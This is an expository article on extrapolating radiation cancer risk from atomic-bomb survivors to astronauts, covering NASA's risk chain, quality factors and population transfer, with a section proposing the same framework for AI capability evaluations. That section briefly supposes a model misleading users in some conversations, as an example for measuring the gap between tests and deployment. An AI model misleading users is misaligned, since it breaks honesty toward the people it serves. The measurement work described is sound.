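# Extrapolation uncertainty in radiation risk estimates as a model for AI capability evaluations

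## Estimating harm in a population that has not been studied

Extrapolation uncertainty arises when people measure an effect in one group or setting and apply the result to another. It is routine in radiation protection, the field that sets limits on exposure to ionising radiation. The field's models of cancer risk rest mainly on survivors of the 1945 atomic bombings of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, but its limits also have to cover people exposed in very different ways, such as nuclear workers and astronauts. People who test artificial intelligence (AI) systems for dangerous abilities face a similar problem. They observe a system under test conditions and must judge how much harm will follow once the public uses it.

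Astronauts are an extreme case. NASA, the US space agency, estimates each crew member's risk of exposure-induced death (REID), the lifetime probability of dying from a cancer caused by space radiation. It cannot do this by counting deaths among earlier crews, because fewer than thirty people have travelled beyond Earth's magnetic field, none of them for more than two weeks, and radiation-induced cancers take years to appear. The US National Academies list the lack of direct epidemiological observations among the reasons the risk is hard to assess. Waiting for enough data would take a very long time. Suppose that 20 in 100 unexposed people die of cancer and that a mission raises the number to 23. By a standard sample-size calculation, researchers would have to follow about 1,400 astronauts until death to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference, even if they knew the unexposed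 rate exactly.

### Radiation dose and radiation type

Radiation risk estimates start with absorbed dose, the energy that radiation deposits per kilogram of tissue. It is measured in grays (Gy), where one gray is one joule per kilogram. The same dose does more harm when the energy is deposited close together. Linear energy transfer (LET) measures this concentration as the energy a particle deposits per unit length of its track, usually in thousands of electronvolts per micrometre (keV/µm).

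The bombs exposed the survivors mostly to low-LET radiation, chiefly gamma rays. In deep space the main hazard is galactic cosmic rays, which are atomic nuclei that arrive from outside the solar system at very high energy and pass through most shielding. According to the National Academies' *Space Radiation and Astronaut Health* (2021), they are about 85 percent protons, 14 percent helium nuclei and 1 percent heavier nuclei, or heavy ions, which have a high LET.

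A small calculation shows the difference. Slaba, Werneth and colleagues (2026), in *NASA Space Cancer Risk Model 2025*, relate dose to LET by the formula

D = L × F / 6.24

where D is the absorbed dose in gray, L the LET in keV/µm, and F the number of particles that cross each square micrometre. Take a cell nucleus with a cross-section of 100 square micrometres. A single heavy ion with an LET of 150 keV/µm, a typical value for fast iron, gives it 0.24 Gy. Gamma rays deposit their energy through electrons with an LET of roughly 0.3 keV/µm, so about 500 of those electrons must cross the nucleus to give the same dose. The gamma-ray energy ends up scattered through the nucleus, while the ion leaves all of its energy along one line. Dense tracks of this kind can break DNA in several places close together. Cells find such clustered damage harder to repair, and the National Academies consider this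 the likely reason why heavy ions do more harm per gray.

To allow for the difference, NASA multiplies absorbed dose by a quality factor, which depends only on LET in its 2025 model. The product is the dose equivalent, in sieverts (Sv). For gamma rays the factor is about 1, so 1 Gy counts as 1 Sv. NASA uses the quality factor in place of many separate measurements of relative biological effectiveness, which is the gamma-ray dose that produces a given effect divided by the dose of another radiation that produces the same effect. Cosmic rays are a mixture of particle types, and Slaba and colleagues sum the dose equivalents of all of them, assuming that the particles' effects add up.

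NASA can check the physical part of this work against instrument readings. For Artemis I, the uncrewed flight around the Moon in 2022, modellers calculated the absorbed doses before they saw the readings. Slaba and colleagues report that the calculations came within 5 percent of the measurements in free space, 7 percent on the surface of Mars and 12 to 24 percent on the International Space Station. The biological part has no such check, because checking it would require a count of cancer deaths.

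### The estimate as a chain

In words, the radiation estimate runs as follows:

added cancer risk = risk per unit dose in survivors × population correction ÷ dose-rate correction × quality factor × absorbed dose

The risk per unit dose comes from the Life Span Study, the long-term follow-up of atomic bomb survivors in Hiroshima and Nagasaki. This risk must be adjusted for other populations because the same dose may not add the same risk everywhere. Stomach cancer is more common in Japan than in the United States, and breast cancer is less common. The estimated risk for an American therefore depends on whether radiation multiplies the risk a person already has (excess relative risk) or adds a fixed amount to it (excess absolute risk).

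The dose-rate correction is called the dose and dose-rate effectiveness factor (DDREF). The survivors received their dose almost at once, whereas an astronaut receives it over months, and slow exposure generally does less damage per unit dose. According to the National Academies, national and international committees recommend values from about 1.5 to about 3. NASA uses 1.5 for solid cancers. It applies no DDREF to leukaemia, because the curve it uses for that disease already allows for low doses.

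Illustrative numbers show how the links combine. If the survivors' risk is 7.5 percent per sievert and the population correction is 1, dividing by a DDREF of 1.5 gives 5 percent per sievert. An absorbed dose of 0.2 Gy with an average quality factor of 3 is 0.6 Sv, so the added risk is 3 percent. If the true quality factor is 6, the added risk is 6 percent. Because the links are multiplied or divided, a twofold error in any one of them changes the result twofold, however well researchers know the rest.

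NASA's full calculation treats each tissue and each year of age separately. It multiplies the added rate of cancer death at each age by the probability of surviving to that age. It counts no added solid cancers in the first five years after exposure and no added leukaemia in the first two. Slaba and colleagues give the result for a 35-year-old woman who has never smoked and spends 643 days in deep space behind about seven centimetres of aluminium. Her effective dose, a weighted average of the dose equivalent over the body's tissues, is 661 millisieverts (mSv). Her mean REID is 3 percent, with an upper 95 percent confidence bound of 7.5 percent. The quality factor is the largest source of uncertainty.

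The width of that range has affected NASA's dose limits. In 2021 NASA required the upper bound of each astronaut's REID to stay at or below 3 percent. According to the National Academies, this allowed about 180 mSv for a 30-year-old woman and about 700 mSv for a 60-year-old man. A 180-day stay on the space station exposed astronauts to 50 to 120 mSv, but everyone on a Mars mission would have exceeded the limit. NASA then proposed a single career limit of about 600 mSv, based on the mean risk for a 35-year-old woman, and the National Academies supported the change in *NASA Should Update Astronaut Radiation Exposure Limits, Improve Communication of Cancer Risks*. The 643-day mission would just meet the 3 percent limit if NASA used the mean, but its upper bound is two and a half times the limit.

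### Tests of AI systems and harm in use

A capability evaluation tests what an AI system can do under set conditions. For example, evaluators may ask a model expert-level questions about viruses, or give it software with known security flaws and count how many it can exploit. The result is a score or a success rate. Companies and governments base highly consequential release decisions partly on such results, as Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) note in the *International AI Safety Report*. Those decisions concern how many more attacks, frauds or accidents will happen once the model is in use, which the score does not measure.

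In *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, Barnett and Thiergart (2024) note that if a system correctly answers 60 percent of the questions in a standard set, evaluators can expect a similar result on further questions from that set, but real tasks do not come from it. The score also depends on how hard the testers try. In one test GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model from 2023, exploited 5 percent of the software flaws in a certain class. After a different team built better supporting software around it, the same model exploited 71 percent on the first attempt and all of them when it could try repeatedly. Barnett and Thiergart conclude that evaluations can establish a lower bound on what a system can do but not an upper bound.

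Bengio and colleagues use "evaluation gap" to mean the difference between a system's test results before release and its behaviour in the real world. They trace it partly to benchmarks that don't measure the ability they are meant to measure. But even results on a sound benchmark may predict little about real use, and no one can write tests in advance for every way a system might fail.

The size of the gap could be expressed as a transfer factor, a new term for the rate of an outcome in deployment divided by the rate that a test predicted. If a test predicts that a model will mislead users in 2 of every 10,000 conversations and the model does so in 5, the transfer factor is 2.5. OpenAI already collects the figures needed to calculate this ratio. *Deployment Simulation* describes how the company replays past conversations with a new model before release to see how often undesired behaviour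 occurs. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams and colleagues (2026) use that rate as a forecast of the rate after release, then repeat the measurement on real conversations to see whether the forecast held. They also report that the simulation remains informative when it starts from public chat data, so researchers outside the company could use it too.

This works because the outcome is visible in the conversation. If a user does harm with a model's advice months later, the company's records contain the advice but not the harm, so the numerator of the ratio is missing.

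### Sampling error, natural variation and deep uncertainty

Sampling error comes from observing a limited number of cases. If 30 people in a sample of 1,000 fall ill, the true rate could easily be 2 or 4 percent, and a larger sample would narrow that range. Natural variation remains however many cases are observed. Two astronauts who receive the same dose differ in their bodies and their luck, and an AI model can give two answers to the same question. More data would measure this variation more precisely but not reduce it.

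Deep uncertainty exists when people do not know, or cannot agree on, the right model of a system or the probabilities to use in it. RAND's *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty* also includes disagreement about how to value the outcomes, and *Structuring Decisions Under Deep Uncertainty* (Helgeson, 2018) also counts incomplete knowledge of which actions are available. The first, narrower definition is enough for estimating harm.

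Mogensen and Thorstad (2022), in *Tough enough?*, start from a distinction in decision theory that Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa drew in 1957 between decisions under risk, where the probabilities are known, and decisions under uncertainty, where they are unknown or meaningless. Walker, Harremoës and colleagues (2003), in *Defining Uncertainty*, replace this pair with a scale. Probabilities adequately describe statistical uncertainty, including sampling error. Under scenario uncertainty, analysts can list what might happen but cannot say how likely each outcome is. Under recognised ignorance, they lack a sound basis even for the list. Mogensen and Thorstad suggest adding a level between statistical and scenario uncertainty for cases where the evidence supports a range of probabilities but no single figure.

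Natural variation does not have a fixed place on this scale, as an example quoted by Walker and colleagues shows. Babies vary in weight, but anyone with the records for Washington, D.C. in 2000 can state the distribution of that year's birth weights precisely. In 2003, however, the distribution for 2020 was itself uncertain. Similarly, records can describe the variation among the survivors, but the distribution for future Mars crews is uncertain.

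Walker and colleagues also say that statistics alone are enough only if the model describes the phenomenon reasonably well and its data represent the circumstances in which people will use it. Otherwise, deeper kinds of uncertainty matter more than the statistical kind. Neither the Life Span Study nor a typical capability evaluation clearly meets this condition. NASA still assigns probability distributions to most steps in its calculation, and some of these rest on judgement. The distribution for the DDREF, for instance, reflects what Slaba and colleagues call a subjective assessment of several statistical analyses. These distributions let NASA calculate a range, but the range can be no better than the judgements behind it. It also leaves out some doubts, such as whether heavy ions and gamma rays have biological effects of the same general kind. The model assumes they do, but animal experiments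 have given conflicting results.

### Possible counterparts for AI

No published work appears to apply the radiation chain to AI systems, so the pairings in this table are unsourced proposals. The sections that follow test each one.

| Link in the radiation chain | Possible counterpart for AI |
|---|---|
| Risk per unit dose in survivors | Rate of success or misbehaviour in a test |
| Population correction | Correction from the users and tasks in the test to those in deployment |
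| Dose-rate correction | Correction from short, intensive testing to long, scattered use |
| Quality factor | Correction from familiar kinds of system or misuse to unfamiliar ones |
| Absorbed dose | No obvious counterpart |

The transfer factor would be the product of all the corrections in the middle of the table. The population correction looks the most promising, since evaluators can in principle compare test users with real ones. The analogies for dose rate and radiation quality are looser and may turn out to be only verbal. Absorbed dose is the most serious difficulty, because the calculation needs a measured quantity as its last term. A company can count queries or hours of use, but an hour of proofreading does not carry the same potential for harm as an hour of writing malicious code.

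## Evidence from atomic-bomb survivors and its transfer to other populations

### The Life Span Study

The Life Span Study has tracked deaths among 120,321 people since 1950. It is run by the Radiation Effects Research Foundation in Hiroshima and Nagasaki, which the Japanese and US governments fund equally. *Solid Cancer Incidence among the Life Span Study of Atomic Bomb Survivors* (Grant, Brenner and colleagues, 2017) describes how the members were chosen. Japan's 1950 census counted about 284,000 survivors, of whom roughly 190,000 still lived in one of the two cities. From this group the researchers selected about 54,000 people who had been within 2.5 kilometres of the point beneath the explosion, and about 40,000 who had been between 2.5 and 10 kilometres away, matched to the nearer group by city, sex and age. The other 26,580 members were out of town when the bombs fell, and their records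 help researchers estimate how much cancer would have occurred without radiation.

Japan's family register records nearly every death in the country, so researchers have lost track of only 0.07 percent of the cohort, according to *Eight decades of research on the long-term health effects of radiation* (Kamiya, Sakata and Rajaraman, 2025). At the end of 2020, 21 percent of the members were still alive, at an average age of 83. Researchers take causes of death from death certificates, and new cases of cancer, fatal or not, mainly from registries in Hiroshima and Nagasaki that go back to 1958. Grant and colleagues count each person's first solid cancer (a tumour in an organ rather than a cancer of the blood or lymph) and exclude tumours discovered only at autopsy.

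The survivors wore no dosimeters, so researchers have to reconstruct their doses. They start with the radiation each bomb released and reduce it to account for the distance it travelled through air, the hills and buildings in the way, and the tissue covering each organ. US field tests in Nevada between 1957 and 1962 measured how much radiation passed through Japanese-style wooden houses. Interviewers asked survivors where they had been, on which floor, how far from a window, and whether they had been sitting or standing. The final weighted dose is the gamma-ray dose plus ten times the neutron dose, because neutrons do more damage per gray.

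The researchers have revised these doses several times. The latest revision restored digits that early computer files had cut from the map coordinates and corrected distortions in the wartime maps. Grant and colleagues still assume a typical error of 35 percent in each person's dose and adjust their results for it. They exclude 6,473 people whose shielding was unknown or too complex to model. Kamiya and colleagues report that most doses were low, with 80 percent of the cohort below 0.1 Gy and only 2 percent at 1 Gy or more.

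### Cancer among the survivors

Brenner, Preston and colleagues (2022), in *Comparison of All Solid Cancer Mortality and Incidence Dose-Response*, analysed 22,538 new solid cancers and 15,419 solid cancer deaths between 1958 and 2009. They report excess relative risk (ERR), the added risk as a fraction of the risk without exposure. An ERR of 0.46 at 1 Gy means 46 percent more cancer than among similar people with no dose. The figures below are ERR per gray for a 70-year-old who was 30 at the time of the bombing, with 95 percent confidence intervals.

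| Outcome | Men | Women | Both sexes |
|---|---|---|---|
| New solid cancers | 0.28 (0.19 to 0.38) | 0.64 (0.52 to 0.77) | 0.46 (0.38 to 0.54) |
| Deaths from solid cancer | 0.28 (0.18 to 0.40) | 0.60 (0.46 to 0.74) | 0.44 (0.35 to 0.54) |

Grant and colleagues attribute 992 of the cohort's 22,538 cancer cases, or about 4 percent, to radiation.

The intervals in the table also depend on the assumption that risk rises in a straight line with dose. For new cancers, a straight line fits well in women, but Grant and colleagues found that the line curves upward in men, with an ERR of 0.20 at 1 Gy (0.12 to 0.28) but only 0.010 at 0.1 Gy (−0.0003 to 0.021). A straight line from zero to 0.20 would give 0.020 at 0.1 Gy, twice the fitted value. For cancer deaths, Brenner and colleagues found clear curvature in women and borderline curvature in men. They suspect that the curvature depends partly on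 which cancers make up the total and on age at exposure.

This matters because radiation protection is mostly concerned with low doses, where the cohort provides the least information. Grant and colleagues estimated an ERR for new cancers of 0.49 per gray, with an interval from 0.026 to 1.01, when they used only doses up to 0.1 Gy to set the slope. For deaths among women in the same dose range, Brenner and colleagues' estimate was 93 percent lower than one from an earlier model and a shorter follow-up. About three quarters of that drop came from the change of model and the rest from the extra years of data.

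Kamiya and colleagues report that excess leukaemia deaths appeared about two years after the bombings, peaked after six to eight years and then fell quickly, although some excess has persisted for more than fifty years. Excess solid cancers took about ten years to appear. According to *The importance of data from the atomic bomb survivors*, the study's first report, in 1962, confirmed the excess of leukaemia deaths but found no other effect of radiation on mortality. The reports of 1964 and 1965 then found excess deaths from solid cancer. An evaluation that stopped in 1962 would have missed these solid cancer deaths, which turned out to be the larger part of the harm.

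*A restatement of the natural science evidence base concerning the health effects* reports that a dose of 1 Gy increases deaths from solid cancer by 50 percent but quadruples the risk of death from leukaemia. The newest leukaemia models, from *Leukaemia and lymphoma radiation risk models from atomic bomb survivors* (Becker, Heinzl and colleagues, 2026), still use data that end in 2001.

Quadrupling the risk of a rare disease can still add only a small number of deaths. Suppose 20 percent of people die of solid cancer and 0.5 percent die of leukaemia. A 50 percent increase in the risk of dying of solid cancer adds 10 percentage points, while quadrupling the risk for leukaemia adds 1.5. A relative risk therefore means little without the baseline risk, which differs between countries.

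### Relative and absolute risk

There are two common ways to write the risk from a dose D:

relative model: cancer rate = baseline rate × (1 + ERR × D)

absolute model: cancer rate = baseline rate + EAR × D

The excess absolute risk (EAR) is the number of extra cases per person per year. Both the EAR and the excess relative risk (ERR) are given here per unit dose. The two models describe the same extra cancers among the survivors, so the EAR must equal the ERR multiplied by the baseline rate, apart from small differences in how well each model fits.

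The National Research Council's *Health Risks from Exposure to Low Levels of Ionizing Radiation* (2006), usually called BEIR VII, fitted both models to the same 12,778 cases. For a 60-year-old who was 30 or older at exposure, the ERR per sievert was 0.33 in men (0.24 to 0.47) and 0.57 in women (0.44 to 0.74). The EAR was 22 extra cases a year per 10,000 men at 1 Sv (15 to 30) and 28 per 10,000 women (22 to 36). Women's excess was therefore 73 percent larger than men's in relative terms but only 27 percent larger in absolute terms, mainly because women in the cohort have a lower baseline cancer rate at that age, so a similar number of extra cases is a larger fraction of it.

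In the BEIR VII models, the excess relative risk falls by about 19 percent between the ages of 60 and 70, while the excess absolute risk rises by about 54 percent. Both can happen because baseline cancer rates climb steeply over those ten years.

The relative and absolute models give different predictions when applied to a population with a different baseline. Suppose a cancer affects 10 percent of people in population A and 2 percent in population B, and a certain dose produces an ERR of 0.3 in A. Under either model, the dose adds 3 percentage points in A. In B, the relative model predicts an increase of 0.3 × 2 = 0.6 points, while the absolute model predicts the same 3 points as in A. The predictions differ by a factor of five, which is the ratio between the baselines, and more data from A would not reduce that difference.

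Most committees give each model some weight. Let w be the population transfer weight, the share given to the relative model. With w = 0.7, an arithmetic mean for population B is

0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 3 = 1.32 percent

and a geometric mean, which averages the logarithms, is

0.6^0.7 × 3^0.3 ≈ 0.97 percent

If r is the baseline in the new population divided by the baseline in the old one, the population correction to the absolute excess is w × r + (1 − w) for the arithmetic mean and r^w for the geometric mean. When r is 1, both corrections are 1 and the weight w makes no difference. For any other r and any weight between 0 and 1, the arithmetic mean is larger, even if the survivors have the lower baseline. For example, with baselines of 2 percent in the old population and 10 percent in the new one, the arithmetic mean is 2.28 percent and the geometric mean is about 1.85 percent.

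Comparing smokers and non-smokers in the cohort gives a hint about which model is right, because their baseline cancer rates differ. Grant and colleagues tested whether radiation multiplies the risk from smoking or adds to it. The additive version fitted better, although they used the multiplicative one for most of their results to allow comparison with earlier studies. This is some evidence for the absolute model, but only for baseline differences caused by smoking. The difference in stomach cancer rates between Japan and the United States has other causes, and radiation may interact with those differently.

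### Three ways of combining the models

The National Research Council, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and NASA all start from the survivors and all use both models, but they combine them differently. BEIR VII takes a weighted geometric mean. EPA (2011) adopted most of the BEIR VII models but replaced the geometric mean with an arithmetic one for many cancer sites. NASA treats the weight as a probability. Each time it runs its calculation, it draws either the relative or the absolute model at random for each site. In the example above, the three rules give these results for population B:

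| Organisation | Rule | Added risk with w = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| National Research Council | Weighted geometric mean | 0.97 percent |
| EPA | Weighted arithmetic mean | 1.32 percent |
| NASA | Random draw of one model | 0.6 percent in 70 percent of draws, 3 percent in the rest |

NASA's draws average 1.32 percent, the same as EPA's value. EPA's rule gives only that compromise value, while NASA's draws carry the disagreement between the two models into the final range. NASA's method also treats one model or the other as entirely right for each cancer. If radiation partly adds to the baseline risk and partly multiplies it, the true value lies between the two models' values, so none of the draws will match it.

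Slaba and colleagues list NASA's weights, which have not changed since 2012:

| Cancer site | Weight on the relative model |
|---|---|
| Breast | 0 |
| Lung, leukaemia | 0.5 |
| Most other sites | 0.7 |
| Thyroid | 1 |

NASA generally followed BEIR VII here, except for lung cancer and leukaemia. A weight fixed at 0 or 1 is not sampled, so NASA's range for breast and thyroid cancer includes no uncertainty about transfer. There is some reason for confidence at these two sites, because the National Research Council had pooled analyses of both cancers alongside the survivor data and found them especially helpful. But pooled data can hardly justify the certainty that a weight of exactly 0 or 1 implies.

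The chosen model enters NASA's formula for solid cancer as follows, before the allowance for the delay between exposure and disease:

added rate of new cancers = [w × ERR × baseline rate + (1 − w) × EAR] × dose equivalent ÷ DDREF

where the DDREF is the dose-rate correction. NASA then converts new cases into deaths by multiplying by the ratio of cancer deaths to cancer cases in the baseline population. It takes this route because death certificates often misstate the site of a cancer and because deaths at any one site are few.

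NASA bases its baseline cancer rates on Americans who have never smoked, since they resemble astronauts more closely than the average American does. The current figures come from 2018, 2019 and 2021, omitting 2020 because the pandemic disrupted the records. Analysts remove the share of cancer that smoking causes and assign this adjustment an uncertainty of 15 percent. The adjustment lowers the lung-cancer baseline, which reduces the relative model's prediction in proportion but does not change the absolute model's prediction. The choice between the models therefore matters a great deal for lung cancer, one of the sites where NASA gives them equal weight.

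Transfer is one of several sources of error, and their combined uncertainty is large even for gamma rays on Earth. EPA estimates that a low dose spread over the whole US population causes cancer in 11.6 percent of people per gray, with a 90 percent interval from 5.6 to 21 percent. The estimate for cancer deaths is 5.8 percent per gray, with an interval from 2.8 to 10 percent. The upper end of each interval is almost four times the lower end, and neither interval accounts for cosmic rays.

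### The sex difference in lung cancer

According to NCRP, a US council that advises on radiation protection, the risk of radiation-induced lung cancer among the survivors is nearly three times as high for women as for men. When NASA set its radiation limits by individual lifetime risk, this result from a single cohort restricted how long women could spend in space, which directly affected their careers.

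Some of the difference may come from smoking. Among the survivors who answered questions about it, 85 percent of the men and about 20 percent of the women had smoked. If radiation adds a similar number of lung cancers in both sexes, the relative increase will be greater in women, because fewer of them would have developed the disease anyway. For all solid cancers, Grant and colleagues found that the ERR in women was 1.81 times that in men when they assumed that radiation multiplies the risk from smoking, but 1.33 times when they assumed that the two risks add. Almost all of the change came from the men, whose ERR rose from 0.33 to 0.48 per gray because the comparison was now with non-smokers. The choice of assumption probably matters more for lung cancer, which depends more on smoking than most cancers do.

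The sex difference might also disappear when exposure is gradual. NASA asked NCRP to look for the difference in people exposed gradually or repeatedly. NCRP began a study of 170,000 medical radiation workers, half of them women, and planned to compare them with nuclear workers, tuberculosis patients who had many X-rays, and other groups. NCRP also planned to review how NASA transfers lung-cancer risk from one population to another.

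American medical workers differ from the atomic-bomb survivors not only in dose rate but also in nationality, smoking habits and baseline risk. If the sex difference is absent among these workers, the reason could be their slower exposure, or the difference could have been specific to Japan in the 1940s and 1950s, when smoking was common among men but not women. Either explanation would weaken the case for applying the threefold ratio to astronauts, who are exposed slowly and rarely smoke.

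For all solid cancers together, workers exposed slowly appear to have a similar excess relative risk (ERR) per unit dose to the survivors. *Updated Mortality Analysis of SELTINE, the French Cohort of Nuclear Workers, 1968–2014* quotes an ERR of 0.47 per gray (90 percent interval 0.18 to 0.79) from INWORKS, an international study of 308,297 nuclear workers. The estimate for the French workers alone was 0.71, but its 95 percent interval of −0.28 to 1.80 is compatible with no effect or a very large one. A British study of 172,452 workers counted new cancers instead of deaths and found an ERR of 0.52 per sievert (0.11 to 0.96).

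The best test compares similar people. *Risk of cancer associated with low-dose radiation exposure* compares survivors who were between 20 and 59 at exposure with INWORKS members, and reports similar ERRs per gray for death from solid cancer in the two groups. This gives the relative model some support, since most of the workers were not Japanese. But the comparison tests the population correction and the dose-rate correction together. If slow exposure lowered the risk and the move to another population raised it by the same factor, the results would look the same. The figures also combine all cancer sites, so they don't settle the question about lung cancer in women.

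### Limits of a single cohort

All the survivors were exposed in August 1945, so those who were ten at the time were born around 1935 and those who were forty were born around 1905. Over the following decades, Japanese rates of stomach, colon, lung and breast cancer changed as the country adopted Western habits. The National Research Council points out that separating the effect of being young at exposure from the effect of being born later requires outside information on how radiation risk depends on baseline cancer rates. Transferring the survivors' risk estimates to other populations requires the same information.

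The cohort also includes only people who survived until 1950. By the end of 1945, about 140,000 people had already died in Hiroshima and 74,000 in Nagasaki. The leukaemia excess began around 1947, so its first years are missing from the data. The gap is longer for non-fatal cancers because nobody recorded them systematically before 1958.

Some doses may be wrong in ways that the 35 percent allowance does not cover. The reconstruction includes only radiation from the explosions, not fallout or the radioactivity that neutrons created in soil and buildings. Kamiya and colleagues consider this residual radiation minor. By one estimate, a person who spent twelve hours 500 metres from the centre of Hiroshima on the day after the bombing received about 15 mSv. Kamiya and colleagues also argue that the residual dose probably varied little between people with high and low initial doses, in which case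 omitting it would hardly affect the risk estimates.

Ohtaki, Otani and colleagues (2025) disagree in *Effects of non-initial radiation exposure on solid cancer mortality risk*. They compared cancer deaths by distance and direction from the explosion among 43,056 Hiroshima survivors in a separate university database. Deaths were unusually high to the west, so they inferred residual doses of more than 2 Sv for men there. A 2026 commentary on their work, *Methodological considerations on the estimation of non-initial radiation effects*, notes that established estimates are about a hundred times lower, at 20 to 30 mGy. Inferring a dose from excess deaths is a weak method, because anything else that raised cancer rates in the western districts would look like radiation. But the commentary accepts that the uneven pattern of deaths is real and that nobody has fully explained it. If even part of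 it came from residual radiation, some people whom the study counts as having low doses actually had high ones.

The cohort is least informative about the radiation astronauts encounter, since none of the survivors' dose came from heavy ions. A small part of it came from neutrons, but the standard analyses assume a factor of ten for the neutrons' biological effect rather than estimating it from the survivors' cancers.

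## Animal and cell evidence on unfamiliar kinds of radiation

NASA relies on experiments at particle accelerators to estimate the effect of heavy ions. Researchers expose mice or cells to a beam of ions and similar mice or cells to gamma rays, then compare the results as a ratio. A mouse may be far more prone to radiation-induced cancer than a human, but this difference cancels out of the ratio if it applies equally to both kinds of radiation.

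### Ratios of dose and ratios of effect

The relative biological effectiveness (RBE) of an ion compares two doses that have the same effect:

RBE = gamma-ray dose ÷ ion dose

The RBE usually changes with the dose, because the two dose-response curves have different shapes. Suppose that D gray of gamma rays cause D + D² extra tumours per 100 mice, while D gray of heavy ions cause 20 × D. The squared term is common for gamma rays, since at higher doses two tracks are more likely to hit the same small target. One gray of ions then causes 20 extra tumours. It takes 4 Gy of gamma rays to cause as many, so the RBE is 4. At lower doses the ratio is larger:

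| Ion dose | Extra tumours per 100 mice | Gamma-ray dose with the same effect | RBE | Relative effects ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 Gy | 20 | 4 Gy | 4 | 10 |
| 0.1 Gy | 2 | 1 Gy | 10 | 18 |
| 0.01 Gy | 0.2 | 0.17 Gy | 17 | 20 |

As the dose approaches zero, the squared term becomes negligible and the RBE approaches 20. This limit is RBEmax:

RBEmax = initial slope of the ion curve ÷ initial slope of the gamma-ray curve

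The relative effects ratio, in the last column, divides the effect of the ions by the effect of the same dose of gamma rays. At 1 Gy, the ions produce 20 tumours and the gamma rays produce 2, so the ratio is 10. Experiments are cheaper because the ratio needs measurements at only one dose. It also works when the curves bend sharply or have a threshold. The ratio is used to multiply the risk, rather than the dose as with the RBE. When both curves are straight lines, the two ratios are equal at every dose.

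NASA bases its quality factor on RBEmax, which suits astronauts because their dose arrives slowly and in small amounts. But RBEmax is uncertain because its denominator is the slope of the gamma-ray response at low doses, which cause so few tumours that researchers struggle to measure it. A very small slope makes the ratio very large. *A New Approach to Reduce Uncertainties in Space Radiation Cancer Risk Predictions* (Cucinotta, 2015) lists an extreme case from experiments with fission neutrons, which come from splitting heavy atoms and have a high-LET effect in tissue. For certain glandular and reproductive tumours in female mice, the neutrons' RBEmax was 84, but their RBE measured against gamma-ray doses of about 0.5 to 3 Gy was only 7.4. Using X-rays instead of gamma rays as the reference radiation, as many cell experiments did, can also reduce the RBE by a factor of two or more.

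### Building the 2025 quality factor

A quality factor has to cover the whole range of LET found in space, but most experiments test only one or a few ions. Slaba and colleagues found three groups of experiments that each cover many ions and doses in a single type of animal or cell. The first group provides 41 measurements of tumours in the Harderian gland, in the eye socket of mice. The second provides 159 measurements of chromosome damage in human lymphocytes, a type of white blood cell. The third provides 44 measurements of chromosome damage in human skin fibroblasts.

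None of these is a human cancer. People have no Harderian gland, and most of the tumours that form there are benign. Researchers use the gland because radiation induces tumours there easily and quickly, and few unexposed mice develop them. Chromosome damage has the advantage of being measured in human cells, and one epidemiological study linked its frequency in lymphocytes to cancer risk. But laboratories count it before the cells first divide, and many of the damaged cells would die rather than turn cancerous.

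The initial slopes depend on which curve the modellers fit to the measurements. No single type of curve works best for all the data, so Slaba and colleagues combined 21 descriptions of damage to cells that the radiation hits, six options for effects on cells that it misses (non-targeted effects), and three options for cell killing. Both of the latter sets include the option of no effect. This gives 21 × 6 × 3 = 378 models. Each model's weight in the average depends on its Akaike information criterion (AIC), a score that improves with a closer fit and worsens with each extra parameter:

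weight is proportional to exp[−(AIC − lowest AIC) ÷ 2]

A model that scores 2 points worse than the best one therefore gets 37 percent of its weight.

Only 45 of the 378 models contribute to RBEmax for ions, and only four contribute for gamma rays. In many of the others, the RBE keeps growing as the dose falls, so it has no maximum. Slaba and colleagues left those models out because they needed a single limiting value, even though models of this kind fitted the Harderian gland data better.

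To allow for measurement error, the modellers generated 10,000 versions of each dataset and fitted every model to each version. They then divided randomly drawn ion slopes by randomly drawn gamma-ray slopes, which produced 10,000 curves of RBEmax against LET. The average curve for Harderian gland tumours reaches a peak of 24 at an LET of 274 keV/µm. The average lymphocyte curve peaks at a similar value, 26, but at 111 keV/µm. In both cases the upper 95 percent bound is about twice the average.

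The fibroblast curve peaks at only 4, and Slaba and colleagues excluded it because the gamma-ray response was a straight line, unlike in other fibroblast experiments, and the ion data came mostly from low doses. Both would make the ratio too small. But when they discuss other experiments with low values, they suggest that fibroblasts may have a lower RBEmax and cite the excluded dataset as an example, which would mean that part of the low result was real.

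The quality factor itself is a smooth formula. With NASA's preferred values for solid cancer it is

Q = 1 + (5,063 ÷ L) × (1 − e^(−L/68.3))³

where L is the LET in keV/µm. Q is 1 for gamma rays, 2.3 at 10 keV/µm, 25 at 130 and 6 at 1,000. It falls at very high LET because each ion deposits more energy than it needs to do the damage, while fewer ions make up the same dose. At 0.1 Gy and 130 keV/µm, about one ion passes for every two nuclei of 100 square micrometres. At 1,000 keV/µm it is one for every sixteen, so most cells escape altogether.

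The modellers did not take the peak directly from either fitted curve. They averaged five values:

| Evidence | Peak value |
|---|---|
| Harderian gland tumours in mice, ions | 24 |
| Chromosome damage in human lymphocytes, ions | 26 |
| Lung tumours in mice, ions | 9 |
| Tumours in mice and rats, fission neutrons | 29 |
| Shortened lives in mice, fission neutrons | 35 |

The mean is 24.6, which they rounded to 25. The peak position, 130 keV/µm, is roughly the average from eleven sets of experiments, whose peaks range from 69 to 274 keV/µm. The lung value comes from *Heavy-Ion-Induced Lung Tumors* (Chang, Bakke and colleagues, 2022), in which female mice received single doses of 0.03 to 0.80 Gy. It is an RBE at a reference dose of 0.4 Gy, not a low-dose limit, so it probably understates RBEmax. Without it, the mean would be 28.5.

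To estimate the uncertainty, Slaba and colleagues fitted the same formula to each of the 10,000 curves from the two main datasets. The results for the two datasets barely overlapped. The parameter that sets the position of the peak averaged 371 keV/µm for the Harderian gland and 33 keV/µm for lymphocytes. They then used a computer to search for a single set of distributions that met several conditions. The average curve had to match the chosen one, the range of peak positions had to cover the experiments, and the upper 95 percent bound on the peak value had to exceed 60. They chose 60 because some neutron experiments and one study of liver tumours had given values that high. Since they required the bound to exceed 60, the fact that it does is not a finding.

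### Comparison with the 2012 version

For the 2012 version, NASA's modellers set the parameters and their ranges by judgement after a broad review of the experiments. They also gave different quality factors to ions with the same LET, depending on the ions' charge and speed. Slaba and colleagues dropped this distinction because the tumour and chromosome data do not clearly justify it and spacecraft instruments can measure LET more easily.

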